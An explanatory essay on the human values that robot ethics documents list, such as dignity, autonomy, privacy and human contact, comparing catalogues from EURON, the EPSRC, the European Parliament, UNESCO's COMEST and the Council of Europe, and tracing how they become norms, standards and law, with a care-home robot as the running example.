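# Human values affected by robots, and how lists of them become design and legal requirements

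## Values, norms, requirements and laws: the basic ideas

Robot ethics is the branch of the ethics of technology that deals with the design and use of robots. Parliaments, expert groups and professional bodies have contributed to it largely by publishing value catalogues, which are lists of human values that robots may protect or damage, such as dignity, autonomy, privacy, health, wealth and companionship. A value catalogue alone doesn't oblige anyone to do anything, and a value such as dignity is too abstract for an engineer to build or an inspector to measure. Before a listed value can affect a robot's design, someone has to decide what it means, what it requires in a particular place, which features of the robot would meet that requirement, and who may insist on those features. Philosophers, designers, standards committees and legislators each do part of this work, but their vocabularies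 only partly overlap, which causes confusion.

### What counts as a robot

In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose common definitions for the European Union (EU), and named five characteristics of a "smart robot" as a starting point. Such a robot gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its surroundings, and analyses those data. It has at least a minor physical support, adapts its behaviour to its environment, and is not biologically alive. The fifth characteristic, learning from experience, is optional. An annex to the same resolution lists only four characteristics, leaving out the one about life, and does not mark learning as optional.

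Engineers use a narrower definition, which requires movement. A 2025 draft of *Robotics — Vocabulary*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that performs locomotion, manipulation or positioning. A talking box with a camera, fixed to a bedside table, could therefore count as a robot under Parliament's definition but not under ISO's. The difference matters little for the values at stake, since the box films the bedroom either way, and Parliament's wider definition is more useful here. But it can matter a good deal for which rules apply, as can the maker's stated purpose. The ISO draft classifies robots by intended use, so the same hardware can be a service robot or a medical robot depending on what its maker says it is for.

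Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, a survey of risks and policy gaps, give physical harm as the first reason to treat robots separately from other software. A robot can hit, cut or bump someone. It can also cause harm simply by misunderstanding a situation, as when a humanoid sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table. The second reason is sensing. A mobile robot carries its cameras and microphones from room to room, whereas a security camera watches one spot, and researchers have already used simple prompts to get commercial robots to disclose proprietary information. People may also form closer ties with a machine that shares their space. The philosopher Paul Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, attributes this to the human habit of treating machines as agents, which grows stronger the more human-like and interactive the machine is. Social robots encourage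 this habit because they are built to interact through speech, gesture or expression.

Only the first of these differences is a difference in kind, since chatbots also collect data and people grow fond of them too. Perlo and colleagues concede that many of the risks extend those of software and that the term "embodied AI" is partly a marketing device. But a robot that follows a resident down the corridor is harder to get away from than a chatbot on a laptop, which she can close.

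### A robot in a care home

An invented but ordinary example helps to keep the terms apart. A care home buys a wheeled robot about as tall as a seated person, with a screen, a speaker, microphones and a camera. It has three jobs. It drives to a resident's room at set hours and reminds her to take her medicine. If she does not respond, it repeats the reminder, and if she refuses, it notifies a nurse. Between rounds, software checks the camera images for signs that someone has fallen and alerts the staff if it finds any. The robot also talks with the resident about the weather, the news or her grandchildren for as long as she likes.

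This is a care robot, one that assists, monitors or keeps company with people who need care. Its jobs fall within the uses that the European Parliament described for elderly people: prevention, assistance, monitoring, stimulation and companionship. Each job affects several values. The reminder supports her health, but it also affects her autonomy, because she may have her own reasons for skipping a tablet, and her privacy, because the nurse now learns of every refusal. The camera supports her safety but reduces her privacy and perhaps her dignity, and it also films her roommate and visitors, who never agreed to be filmed. The conversation may give her companionship, but it may also displace the company of people, and if she comes to believe that the robot is fond of her, it raises a question of honesty. There are also economic questions about what the home pays, what happens to the care assistants'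 jobs, and whether poorer homes can afford such a robot.

### Six terms, one bathroom door

A value is something people have reason to protect or promote. A value such as privacy is too general to tell a designer what to build, so the next step is a norm, a general rule about what respect for the value demands. *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from the European digital farming project IoF2020, explains that norms can be commands or prohibitions. A prohibition for the care-home robot might be that it must not film residents while they wash or dress. A design requirement is a property of the machine that somebody can check, for instance that a shutter covers the lens whenever the robot enters a bathroom. The Dutch philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel arranged values, norms and design requirements in a three-layer "values hierarchy". Moving down the layers takes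 judgement because, as the IoF2020 guide notes, one layer cannot simply be deduced from another. For example, a team could serve the same norm by keeping the robot out of bathrooms or by replacing its camera with pressure sensors in the floor.

Technical standards collect requirements that a whole industry can share. The European Union defines a standard as a technical specification, adopted by a recognised standards body for repeated use, "with which compliance is not compulsory", though a law or contract can make it compulsory. The obvious example for the care home is ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), which covers mobile servant robots and robots that physically assist or carry people. In June 2026 a successor with a wider scope, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was in its approval phase. Both standards address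 safety hazards such as physical contact, so a rule about filming in bathrooms is outside their scope.

Soft law consists of resolutions, codes and guidelines that influence conduct but that courts do not enforce as such. The European Parliament attached a Charter on Robotics to its resolution, with a voluntary code of conduct for engineers and model licences for designers and users. Under the users' licence, people should consider others' privacy, "including the deactivation of video monitors during intimate procedures". A care home that leaves the video running does not break the law merely by disregarding the licence.

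It may well have broken one on other grounds. Binding law creates duties that courts and authorities can enforce. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the clearest example, since it governs personal data whether a robot's camera or a clerk collects them. Parliament insisted that robotics comply fully with data protection law, but in the same paragraph it asked for clearer rules on how the GDPR applies to cameras and sensors in robots. The voluntary text was therefore more exact than the GDPR about the bathroom. Rules can become more binding on the way from a list to a law without becoming more precise, which is one reason the middle steps matter.

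### Values people hold, and values they have reason to hold

The definition of a value as something people have *reason* to protect is contested, and psychologists use the word differently. Shalom Schwartz (2022), whose theory is a standard reference in social psychology, describes values as beliefs linked to feeling. They refer to desirable goals and serve as standards for judging actions and people, and each person ranks them. They also hold across situations, whereas norms usually concern particular actions. Schwartz distinguishes ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Pursuing one often conflicts with pursuing another. For example, self-direction belongs to a group that emphasises independence and readiness for change, while security belongs to an opposing group that emphasises order and preserving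 the past.

Schwartz's theory explains why a care home resident who ranks self-direction first and a daughter who ranks security first will probably quarrel about the camera. He adds that people are rarely aware of their values until a decision brings two of them into conflict. If he is right, a questionnaire that residents fill in before the robot arrives may not reveal what will bother them later.

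The theory does not determine whether the resident or the daughter has the better case. It describes what people care about, and people can care about the wrong things. Van de Poel (2024) uses discrimination as an example in *Design for values*. Some people find it important to treat those of another race, gender or age differently, but that does not make discrimination morally valuable. A design team that followed every stated preference would have to build discrimination into its designs.

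In *Understanding Good of a Kind and Good for in Terms of Reasons*, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon (2023) restates his "buck-passing" view that to call something good is to say that it has other properties that give us reasons to choose, protect or admire it. Its goodness is not normally a further reason. Someone with nails to drive picks a hammer for its weight, balance and smooth handle, and calling it a good hammer only means that it has such properties. By the same reasoning, a designer who is told that privacy is valuable should look for the particular facts that count against filming, such as a resident's exposure to strangers while undressed.

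Scanlon holds that producing more of something is only one of many responses that values call for. We also have reason to admire some things and to preserve others. This view fits poorly with an engineering habit of turning each value into a score and raising it. He also ties "good of its kind" to a point of view, meaning a set of considerations that one treats as possible reasons. A good spy is good at spying, whether or not anyone has reason to want spying done. Likewise, a robot may be excellent at monitoring from a manager's point of view, but that does not settle whether to monitor.

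Scanlon was replying to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that particular values do themselves provide reasons. Scanlon partly agrees. A person who keeps a friend's secret at some risk to herself acts out of loyalty, and her reason depends on the friendship. Companionship looks similar. If part of its value lies in someone visiting *because* she is a friend, then a robot that relieves loneliness does some good but may not provide that part of companionship's value.

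Slides by van de Poel, which the Dutch association of information professionals KNVI has put online, contain a simple test that a design team could use. The team asks whether a property gives some reason, even one that other reasons may outweigh, for a favourable attitude to the thing. A car's safety gives such a reason, but its being red probably does not. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) compare Schwartz's and Scanlon's definitions and choose Scanlon's, arguing that it imposes fewer constraints and can follow what emerges between a person and a robot. They link their choice to ethical theories that stress individual preferences. This seems a slip, or at least a loose reading, because the attraction of Scanlon's account is that preferring something does not settle whether it is valuable.

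Van de Poel's account has a gap too, since it does not say who should judge which reasons are good. He suggests collective deliberation rather than leaving that judgment to designers or their clients. The participants would scrutinize the values that stakeholders state and may add others. On this view, survey evidence like Schwartz's is a starting point, but it cannot settle whether a value belongs in the design.

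### Two meanings of autonomy

The word "autonomy", which appears on the lists, has two meanings in robotics documents. The European Parliament used both in a single resolution. Its recitals define a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the world independently of external control. The attached Charter defines autonomy as a person's capacity to make an informed, uncoerced decision about the terms of interaction with robots. The only sign of the difference is a remark that a robot's autonomy is purely technological.

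The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an advisory body, objected to the technical use of "autonomous" in its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018) and put the word in quotation marks in the title. The group defines autonomy as people's capacity to set their own standards and choose their own goals in life, and calls applying the term to artefacts "somewhat of a misnomer", though it admits that the usage has already spread. ISO's draft vocabulary has a less demanding definition, the ability to perform intended tasks from current state and sensing, without human intervention. Under that definition, a robot vacuum cleaner has some autonomy.

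Even researchers use the technical sense of "autonomy" inconsistently. According to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, studies that define it precisely have mostly treated it as a single scale of human involvement, while others leave it vague. This vagueness can make results hard to interpret. If people hesitate to deal with an "autonomous" robot, they may dislike losing control or feel threatened by the machine's apparent intelligence, and researchers can't determine which from the finding alone.

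Formosa argues that giving a robot more autonomy does not always leave a person with less, and the care-home robot shows why. If a nurse steers it by remote control and uses it to badger the resident until she swallows the tablet, the resident's autonomy suffers even though the robot has almost none. If the robot fetches her walking frame by itself whenever she asks, it has more autonomy and she is freer to go where she wants.

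Keeping a "human in the loop" does not always protect the autonomy of the person the robot serves. Formosa distinguishes designs in which a human must decide what the robot does, may decide, or cannot decide. In a care home, that human is likely to be a member of staff, so even a robot that requires a human decision can leave the resident with no say. It is safer to use "autonomy" only for persons and "machine autonomy" for a robot's independence from control.

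### The route from list to law

Policy bodies first choose which values to name. Philosophers and lawyers then debate what it takes for a robot to respect values such as dignity and autonomy, while researchers measure how robots affect health and loneliness, and economists measure how they affect jobs, wages and access. Designers translate the values into norms and requirements. They must decide whether to start from a ready-made list or ask the people affected, and what to do when two values conflict. Standards committees turn some of the requirements into tests and numerical limits. Legislators make some of them legally binding, and those in Germany, South Korea, China and the United States have taken different approaches from the European Union's. These steps do not always happen in this order. For example, the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, a year before the European Parliament published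 its list of values for robots.

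## Which values robotics policy documents list

The main lists of values for robotics date from 2004 to 2017. Roboticists wrote the early ones, followed by research funders and lawyers, and then by parliamentary and United Nations bodies. These groups borrowed from one another, so a value that appears on six lists was not chosen independently by six groups.

### Roboticists and research funders, 2004 to 2010

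The World Robot Declaration, issued in Fukuoka, Japan, on 25 February 2004, contains only three expectations: next-generation robots will be partners that coexist with people, assist people physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society. These are forecasts and assign no duties. The declaration does not mention dignity, privacy or autonomy. It presents emotional help from robots as a benefit, while later European lists mostly treat it as a danger.

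Several European authors attribute this to culture. Veruggio writes in *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap* that Japanese mythology lacks the European theme of the rebellious machine. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, the French legal scholar Nevejans (2016) contrasts a Western fear of robots with a Japanese public that grew up with the friendly comic-book robot Astro Boy. She concludes that European legislators may be right to be wary of Asian solutions. Three hopeful sentences from Fukuoka are weak evidence for such a large contrast. Moreover, when industry and legal bodies in Shanghai issued guidelines on humanoid robots in July 2024, they asked manufacturers to safeguard human dignity, much as the European lists do.

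The first long European list also came from roboticists. The European Robotics Research Network (EURON, 2006) funded a workshop in Genoa, coordinated by Gianmarco Veruggio's Scuola di Robotica, and published the outcome as a "Roboethics Roadmap". More than 50 scientists and scholars contributed. The organisers chose participants for their earlier work on the subject, their "cross-cultural attitude" and their interest in applied ethics. They offered the Roadmap to parliaments, laboratories, ethics committees, industry and the press as something to develop further.

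The Roboethics Roadmap lists thirteen principles without explaining them. Dignity and human rights come first. Four principles cover autonomy, informed consent, privacy and confidentiality. Another four concern fairness and mutual support: equality and justice, non-discrimination, solidarity, and the sharing of benefits. The rest deal with benefit and harm, cultural diversity, social responsibility and the biosphere. Veruggio insisted that the Roadmap was not a declaration of principles, since nobody had given the group authority to issue one, but the list is headed "Principles to be followed in Roboethics".

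The Roadmap then goes through eight fields of robotics, from humanoids to toys, and gives benefits, problems and recommendations for each. This half is much more concrete than the principles and has little connection to them. For health-care robots, EURON lists as problems the expense, the machine's dependability, the surgeon's reduced dexterity and the danger of a fatal breakdown, but not dignity, which heads the thirteen principles. For home robots the problems include addiction, privacy and unclear liability, and the contributors recommend monitoring the mental health of lonely people who live with such systems. The contributors think humanoids could make reliable companions, but they also worry about lost jobs, children's attachment and people who confuse the real with the artificial. The effect of technology on "the global distribution of wealth and power" appears in a separate list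 of issues that robotics shares with computing.

In September 2010, Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds university research, and its sister council for the arts and humanities brought together experts from robotics, law, the arts and the social sciences. The experts wrote a much shorter list of five rules for people who design, build and use robots. Under these rules, nobody should design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security. Humans are the responsible agents and should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy. Robots are products, so their makers must ensure safety and security. It must be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. The remaining rule forbids designers to exploit vulnerable users by deceiving them,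 and requires that people be able to tell that a robot is a machine. The Spanish roboticist Torras describes this rule as an agreed principle in *Ethics of Social Robotics*.

The British rules omit dignity, fair shares and the environment. They are closer to norms than to values, which makes them easier to apply. For example, a care home with a talking robot can find out whether its residents know they are talking to a machine.

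### The European Parliament, 2016 and 2017

The European Parliament came to the subject by asking who pays when a robot causes damage. Its Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group in 2015, received a draft report in May 2016, and commissioned Nevejans to study the draft. She welcomed its call for an ethical framework and proposed nine principles. They cover protection from harm, the right to refuse a robot's care, liberty, privacy, managing personal data, protection from manipulation, preserving social ties, equal access, and limits on technology that enhances people beyond normal human abilities.

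Nevejans spells out more of the consequences than most people who write such lists. She begins from Article 1 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which makes human dignity inviolable. Dignity protects people from injury by a robot, but she argues that it also protects people whom the robot would not injure. If a disabled man finds a feeding robot's presence unbearable, his carers must accept his refusal. On privacy and data, she points out that a relative will often buy the robot, and insists that consent come from the person it assists and be more than a formality at the point of sale.

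Her boldest rule, on liberty, is that a human should always be able to make a robot obey, because a robot must respect a person's power to decide. If an order could endanger anyone, the robot must first warn the user in a way that particular user can understand, and it may refuse if the order could endanger third parties. A robot may therefore warn an alcoholic about the next drink, but may not withhold it unless someone else is at risk. To preserve social ties, she proposes that a robot may not replace humans entirely, and that a person left alone with a machine for "a certain length of time" has been cut off from society. She doesn't specify that length of time, which an inspector would need to know.

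The European Parliament adopted its resolution on 16 February 2017 by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. Six other committees had given opinions, and Parliament's Scientific Foresight Unit had helped draft the Charter on Robotics in the annex. In the resolution, Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a directive. The resolution places no duty on robot makers, and later EU law addressed only some of its concerns, by other means.

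Values occur all over this document, in passages with different functions. The lettered recitals at the start give Parliament's reasons, the numbered paragraphs state its positions and requests, and the annex addresses engineers, ethics committees, designers and users. The passages that matter most here are these:

- Recital K warns that robotics could leave a minority of people with a large share of wealth and influence.
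- Recital O holds that designers can and should preserve the "dignity, autonomy and self-determination of the individual", especially in care and companionship.
- Paragraph 3 asks that robots complement human abilities and not replace them, and that humans keep control of intelligent machines at all times. It also draws attention to emotional bonds with robots among children, the elderly and people with disabilities.
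- Paragraph 10 sets out what to consider when assessing the risks of robotics. Dignity, privacy and freedom are on this list, and so are health, safety, security, integrity, non-discrimination, self-determination and data protection.
- Paragraph 13 bases the ethical framework on beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice, then adds the values of the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights.
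- Paragraph 32 calls human contact a fundamental aspect of care and fears that replacing people could "dehumanise caring practices". It also accepts that robots could take over routine tasks and leave staff more time for diagnosis and treatment.

The recital letters differ between versions of the text. The recital on dignity is P in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the committee text behind the resolution. Nevejans's paragraph numbers follow an even earlier draft, from 2016.

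The Charter contains a code of conduct for engineers, which opens with the same four principles as paragraph 13. It defines justice as the fair distribution of the benefits of robotics, particularly the affordability of robots for home care and health care. Later headings cover fundamental rights, precaution, inclusiveness, accountability, safety, privacy and reversibility. Reversibility is unusually close to a design requirement, because it means that users should be able to undo a robot's last action or sequence of actions.

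The "licence" for designers contains thirteen instructions. At every stage, including after delivery, designers should consider what the Charter calls European values: justice, freedom, dignity, self-determination and autonomy. They should build in privacy protection and an obvious off switch, make the robot's decisions traceable, and ensure that people can recognise the robot as a robot. They need a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before testing the robot on people or in a real environment. The licence for users has eight points, which include both entitlements and duties. Users may operate a robot without fear of physical or psychological harm. They must respect human frailty and people's emotional needs, may not collect personal information without explicit consent, and may not turn a robot into a weapon.

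Parliament raises some concerns early in the document that it does not follow up later. Neither licence mentions human contact, the main worry of paragraph 32, so the people who build and use care robots receive no instruction about it. Recital K raises the concern of concentrated wealth, but no numbered paragraph proposes a remedy, although Parliament does ask the Commission to monitor jobs and to study whether social security systems will remain viable. Parliament covers the environment somewhat more fully, with a paragraph on energy use, electronic waste and repair, and a mention of environmental risks in the designers' licence.

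The Charter refers to decisions made "in accordance with a pre-set hierarchy of values" but includes no hierarchy to apply when values conflict. It also had little legal force. Nevejans, commenting on the draft, pointed out that a licence is normally a kind of contract. The users' licence would therefore bind someone only if a contract included it, and the designers' licence had only moral force unless a designer and a customer agreed otherwise. She also found it confusing that one charter, with no legal status itself, combined several texts of different weight.

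### UNESCO and the Council of Europe, 2017

COMEST, UNESCO's world commission on the ethics of science and technology, gives decision-makers ethical principles that look beyond economics, according to British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics*. Pugwash, the scientists' disarmament movement, prompted COMEST's work on robots, which may be why so much of the report is about armed drones and autonomous weapons. A working group began in September 2015 and sent a draft to UNESCO's bioethics committee for comment. COMEST adopted the final report on 14 September 2017.

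UNESCO's *COMEST ziņojums par robotikas ētiku* (2017), the Latvian version of COMEST's report on robotics ethics, lists seven values and principles: human dignity, autonomy, privacy, doing no harm, responsibility, beneficence and justice. COMEST treats human responsibility as what connects the others. It distinguishes robots that follow a fixed program from "cognitive" robots, which learn and whose behaviour people can predict only statistically. For robots with fixed programs, it relies mainly on law. For learning robots, where responsibility is harder to assign, it adds codes of practice and ethical guidelines.

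Unlike the other lists, COMEST's also addresses the possibility that robots may change the values by which people judge them. Care robots could change what people appreciate in care, and sex robots could change what they look for in love. A list of values may then go out of date even if it was correct when written. COMEST therefore recommended introducing new robots cautiously, in small, well-monitored settings, and tracking changes in people's values as well as their behaviour. COMEST did not include the environment among its seven values, but it warned about electronic waste, particularly in developing countries, and included environmental impact among its recommendations.

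The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that includes the European Court of Human Rights, got its list from the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch public institute that studies the social effects of technology. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly commissioned the list as background for *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017), a report by Le Déaut, a French member. In the resulting Rathenau report, *Human rights in the robot age*, Van Est and Gerritsen (2017) matched the problems of six technologies, including care robots, self-driving cars and electronic lifestyle coaches, to established human rights under seven headings: private and family life, dignity, possessions, safety and liability, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, and access to justice and a fair trial. They said that their lists of technologies and problems were not exhaustive.

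They also proposed two new rights: a right not to be measured, analysed or coached, and a right to "meaningful human contact". They derived the latter from the right to family life, which covers forming relationships with other people. On 28 April 2017 the Assembly unanimously adopted a recommendation that took up both ideas but considerably narrowed the right to human contact. It proposed guidelines on recognising new rights, including an opportunity for elderly and disabled people to choose human contact over a robot when they receive care.

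Later lists have mostly come from researchers. One is a road map from a September 2023 seminar in Germany. *A Road Map for Responsible Robotics*, a summary by the Spanish research institute IIIA-CSIC, lists dignity, autonomy, privacy and safety among the road map's core values. All four were already on Parliament's 2017 list. The only visible change is that the road map extends privacy beyond data protection.

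### The lists side by side

The table shows how each catalogue treats seven groups of values. "Value" means the authors present the group as worth protecting or promoting. "Risk" means the group appears only as a danger or problem. A dash means the catalogue does not name it.

| Catalogue | Dignity | Autonomy | Privacy | Safety and health | Justice and wealth | Companionship and human contact | Environment |
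|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Robot Declaration (2004) | – | – | – | value | – | value | – |
| EURON (2006) | value | value | value | value | justice: value; wealth: risk | companionship: value; attachment: risk | value |
| EPSRC rules (2010) | – | – | value | value | – | – | – |
| Nevejans (2016) | value | value | value | value | justice: value | human contact: value; attachment: risk | – |
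| European Parliament (2017) | value | value | value | value | justice: value; wealth: risk | human contact: value; attachment: risk | value |
| UNESCO (2017) | value | value | value | value | justice: value; wealth: risk | risk | risk |
| Van Est and Gerritsen (2017) | value | value | value | value | justice: value | human contact: value; attachment: risk | – |

Safety appears on all seven lists and privacy on six. Dignity and autonomy are on five, and the two lists without them are the shortest. Wealth is on three, each time as a risk. Listing it as a risk gives someone a reason to monitor the concentration of wealth, but it doesn't give designers a goal as a value would, and nobody has said who should do the monitoring.

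### Where the lists come from

The lists drew on human rights law, medical ethics, and experts' worries. Each source tends to include some values and omit others.

Human rights law offers wording that governments have already accepted and courts have interpreted. A right also belongs to someone, which makes it easier to say who has a complaint. But the European Convention on Human Rights mainly protects individuals, and problems that affect a whole society fit badly into it. For example, van Est and Gerritsen discuss under "possessions" whether the buyer of a robotised car really controls it when the manufacturer can disable it remotely, and who owns the data it collects. But they had no heading under the convention's right to property for the possibility that a few firms will own most of the robots. Loneliness was also hard to place, so they had to extend the right to family life and propose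 a new right.

The principles of beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice come from medical ethics. The American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set them out in a 1979 textbook for doctors and medical researchers. The principles include a duty to do good as well as to avoid harm, which rights law largely lacks. They also cover how benefits are distributed, which explains why the European Parliament's engineers' code mentions affordable care robots. Their weakness is that they assume someone like a doctor, who knows the patient and is responsible for the treatment. In a care home, the manufacturer, the manager, the nurse and the relative who signed the form each have part of that role. The code requires robots to act "in the best interests of humans" but doesn't settle whose view of those interests counts.

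EURON's thirteen principles also have a medical origin. Almost all of them match article headings in UNESCO's 2005 Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights, several word for word. EURON left out the headings on human vulnerability and on people who lack the capacity to consent. Those omissions would matter little in a factory, but staff in a dementia ward would probably need those two headings first.

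The widest lists come from experts' worries, which is how dual use, addiction, hacking, lost jobs and environmental damage entered the EURON Roadmap. However, these lists depend heavily on who contributes. Veruggio reports that the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui found three attitudes among roboticists: no interest in ethics, interest in short-term questions, and interest in long-term, global ones such as the gap between rich and poor countries. The Genoa organisers selected for an interest in ethics, so they probably met few uninterested roboticists, though these build robots too. The Roadmap also does not mention care-home residents among its contributors. Worry also affects how much space benefits and harms receive. The Roadmap gives companionship one line among the benefits of humanoids, but it has a longer list of psychological problems, including attachment, fear, panic and confusion.

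Parliament combined all three kinds of material without removing the duplicates. In paragraph 13 alone, autonomy and justice each appear twice, once among the four medical principles and once among the values of EU law. Each word has a slightly different meaning in the two traditions, and a reader cannot tell which meaning Parliament intended.

### How far the lists agree

Experts who compare lists like those in the table are cautious about claiming a consensus on the values that robots should respect, even within Europe. Torras compared earlier categorisations from institutions and researchers and found "some commonalities", but no clear consensus. She then drew up eight categories of her own for social robots, including emotional bonding and the robot's transparency.

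Part of the agreement comes from copying. The designers' licence of 2017 repeats one of the British rules of 2010 almost verbatim when it describes robots "as products" whose makers should use processes that ensure safety and security. The engineers' code also repeats the British point that humans, not robots, are the responsible agents. Nevejans cited the EURON Roadmap, and van Est and Gerritsen paid special attention to the Legal Affairs Committee's report. COMEST discussed both that committee's draft and the Rathenau report before it chose its own seven values. The five lists that include dignity are therefore weaker evidence of agreement than five independent inquiries would be.

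The larger problem is that authors can use the same word to demand different things, and autonomy is the clearest example. Suppose a resident agreed in January to let the care-home robot remind her about her medicine, and in March tells it to stop. For Nevejans, autonomy means that a robot must obey the person it serves, after a warning if the order is dangerous, so the robot should stop. Under the European Parliament's code, autonomy depends on her informed decision about the terms on which she deals with robots. On a natural reading, she made that decision in January, and a reminder in March is consistent with it. Van Est and Gerritsen, who treat autonomy as part of private life, would ask how insistent the robot has become, and whether its makers have exploited her tendency to respond to it as if it were a person. All three positions are defensible, so a manufacturer that wanted to satisfy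 "autonomy" would have to choose between an off command, a consent form and less insistent reminders.

The meaning of dignity varies at least as much. Nevejans uses it to justify refusing a robot. The French association Alliance VITA quotes COMEST as stating that dignity "is inherent to human beings, not to machines or robots". Van Est and Gerritsen connect it with independence and taking part in society, and report the worry that having only objects for company may humiliate an old person. On their account, a robot that lets a man eat without another person's help could increase his dignity, whereas on Nevejans's account his agreement to it matters first.

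The lists seem to agree more on privacy, but they assign the duty to protect it to different people. Under the British rules, designers and operators should obey existing law. Under Parliament's code, engineers should keep individuals unidentifiable except in exceptional circumstances and with clear consent. That standard is demanding for a robot that must recognise the resident it is bringing medication to. Nevejans is mostly concerned with the relative who consents on someone else's behalf.

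The documents differ on who should pay or act to achieve justice. Parliament's code calls for affordable care robots, and Nevejans suggests public and private insurance schemes and tax incentives to make them affordable. For Van Est and Gerritsen, justice mainly means that software must not discriminate and courts must remain fair. EURON's contributors were concerned with the worldwide distribution of wealth and power. These aims can conflict. A government could satisfy the code by subsidising care robots for every pensioner, but if most of the money went to a handful of manufacturers, the subsidy would add to the concentration of wealth that recital K warns against.

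The lists can reasonably be defended. General words allow twenty or forty governments to sign the same text, and once dignity is on a list, a manufacturer at least has to answer a question about it. The lists also agree on some points of substance. None permits a care robot to injure its user for the sake of efficiency. The British rules, COMEST and the Council of Europe's Assembly all insist that responsibility stays with human beings whatever a robot decides, and they mean much the same by it, although COMEST admits that sharing responsibility among designers, makers, sellers and users can leave nobody responsible. The European Parliament is less definite. Its resolution places responsibility on a human "at least at the present stage", but also asks the Commission to explore whether the most sophisticated robots could one day be "electronic persons" that make good the damage they cause.

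The lists conflict outright on human contact, though. Suppose a care home resident finds the staff tiring and would prefer to spend most of the week with a robot. The Assembly's recommendation would let him choose the robot over human contact. Under Nevejans's rule, the robot would count as cutting him off from society if they were alone together for long enough, whatever he preferred. The European Parliament says that human contact is fundamental to care but doesn't say what the home should do if a resident does not want it.

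## Dignity and autonomy: what the words demand of a robot

Most of the longer lists name dignity, yet some critics think medicine and law could do without the word. The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that dignity means no more than respect for persons and their autonomy, and that the word could be dropped "without any loss of content". The psychologist Steven Pinker called it "squishy". Amanda Sharkey (2014), in *Robots and Human Dignity*, takes both criticisms seriously and adds that campaigners for and against euthanasia both appeal to dignity. People also say that every human being has dignity, but that bad care homes strip residents of it.

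Sharkey answers that "dignity" has several senses, and that much of the contradiction disappears once people keep them apart. But the senses have different consequences for a robot, which can do well on one and badly on another.

### Worth that nobody can lose

In human rights law, dignity is the equal worth that people have simply by being human. It does not depend on their health or conduct, and even a prisoner in a concentration camp keeps all of it. But if nothing can take this worth away, it is hard to see how a robot could threaten it.

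In *Demands of Dignity in Robotic Care*, Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen (2019) argue that inalienable worth is a source of demands that other people may or may not meet. A care home resident's worth stays the same whatever the home does, but how far her life reflects that worth depends on her own conduct, how others treat her and the conditions she lives in.

The demands of dignity include duties to refrain and duties to help. They concern a person's needs, her ability to act, and her inner life of thought and feeling. Laitinen and colleagues call it a violation when someone breaks a duty to refrain, and neglect when someone fails in a duty to help. If a care-home robot drives over a resident's foot, that is a violation. If it brings her medicine on time for a month but nobody sits down to talk with her during that time, the home has neglected her, even though the robot has injured no one.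 So a manager can't answer a complaint about dignity just by pointing to the robot's clean safety record.

A robot that is not a moral agent has no duties of its own, so Laitinen and colleagues speak of "ought-to-be" norms. A chair ought to be strong enough to hold a person's weight, and this norm creates ordinary duties for the people who make and sell chairs. Likewise, a care robot ought to be one that supports its user's choices and does not block them. If it fails, its makers, sellers, owners, users and legislators share the responsibility, though how they should divide it remains open.

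Whether a care robot respects a resident's dignity also depends on where the staff are. A nurse may use a robot to lift someone, steer it from another building, or leave it to deal with the resident by itself. Laitinen and colleagues think that care by robots alone amounts to neglect, because machines cannot meet the need for someone who cares. But they think it matters much less that a machine takes a resident's temperature if she has plenty of human company at other times. The same robot can therefore be acceptable in one home and an affront in another, depending on staffing and visitors, which the manufacturer does not control.

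### Dignity in the way others treat a person

When people say that someone has lost her dignity, they usually mean something more personal than equal worth. The Swedish philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt calls it "dignity of identity": a person's self-respect as someone with a history, a future and relationships. Other people, illness and old age can all damage it. Of the kinds of dignity that can vary, Sharkey considers this the most important for care robots. A machine that moves a woman like an object, without her permission, may humiliate her. One that carries her like a baby may also make onlookers respect her less, which can change how they treat her.

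Robots might do better than staff in some respects. They do not lose their temper, and Laitinen and colleagues imagine one that remembers that a certain resident drinks from a glass, never a mug. In homes where staff change often, people forget such preferences. Sharkey is less sure that a robot's good manners would matter much. A robot can address a resident formally and wait for her instructions, but perhaps only the behaviour of people affects her sense of dignity.

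A robot's mere presence can also offend a person's dignity. The HRI Value Compass, an online guide to values in human-robot interaction, describes on its page *Dignity* how an elderly person may feel humiliated when a robot arrives to help with personal tasks, because she concludes that she is not worth a human being's time. Reactions vary across cultures and between individuals. Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, suggest that some frail people might prefer a machine for bathing or using the toilet, since no stranger would then see them. A designer can't know in advance how each resident will react, so on this account of dignity, staff have to ask each one and accept a refusal.

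Asking residents about a robot has limits, though, because someone whom staff have ignored for years may no longer expect anything better and may truthfully say that the robot doesn't bother her. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum calls such attitudes adaptive preferences, and they are one reason she looks at people's opportunities as well as their feelings.

### Dignity as what a person can do

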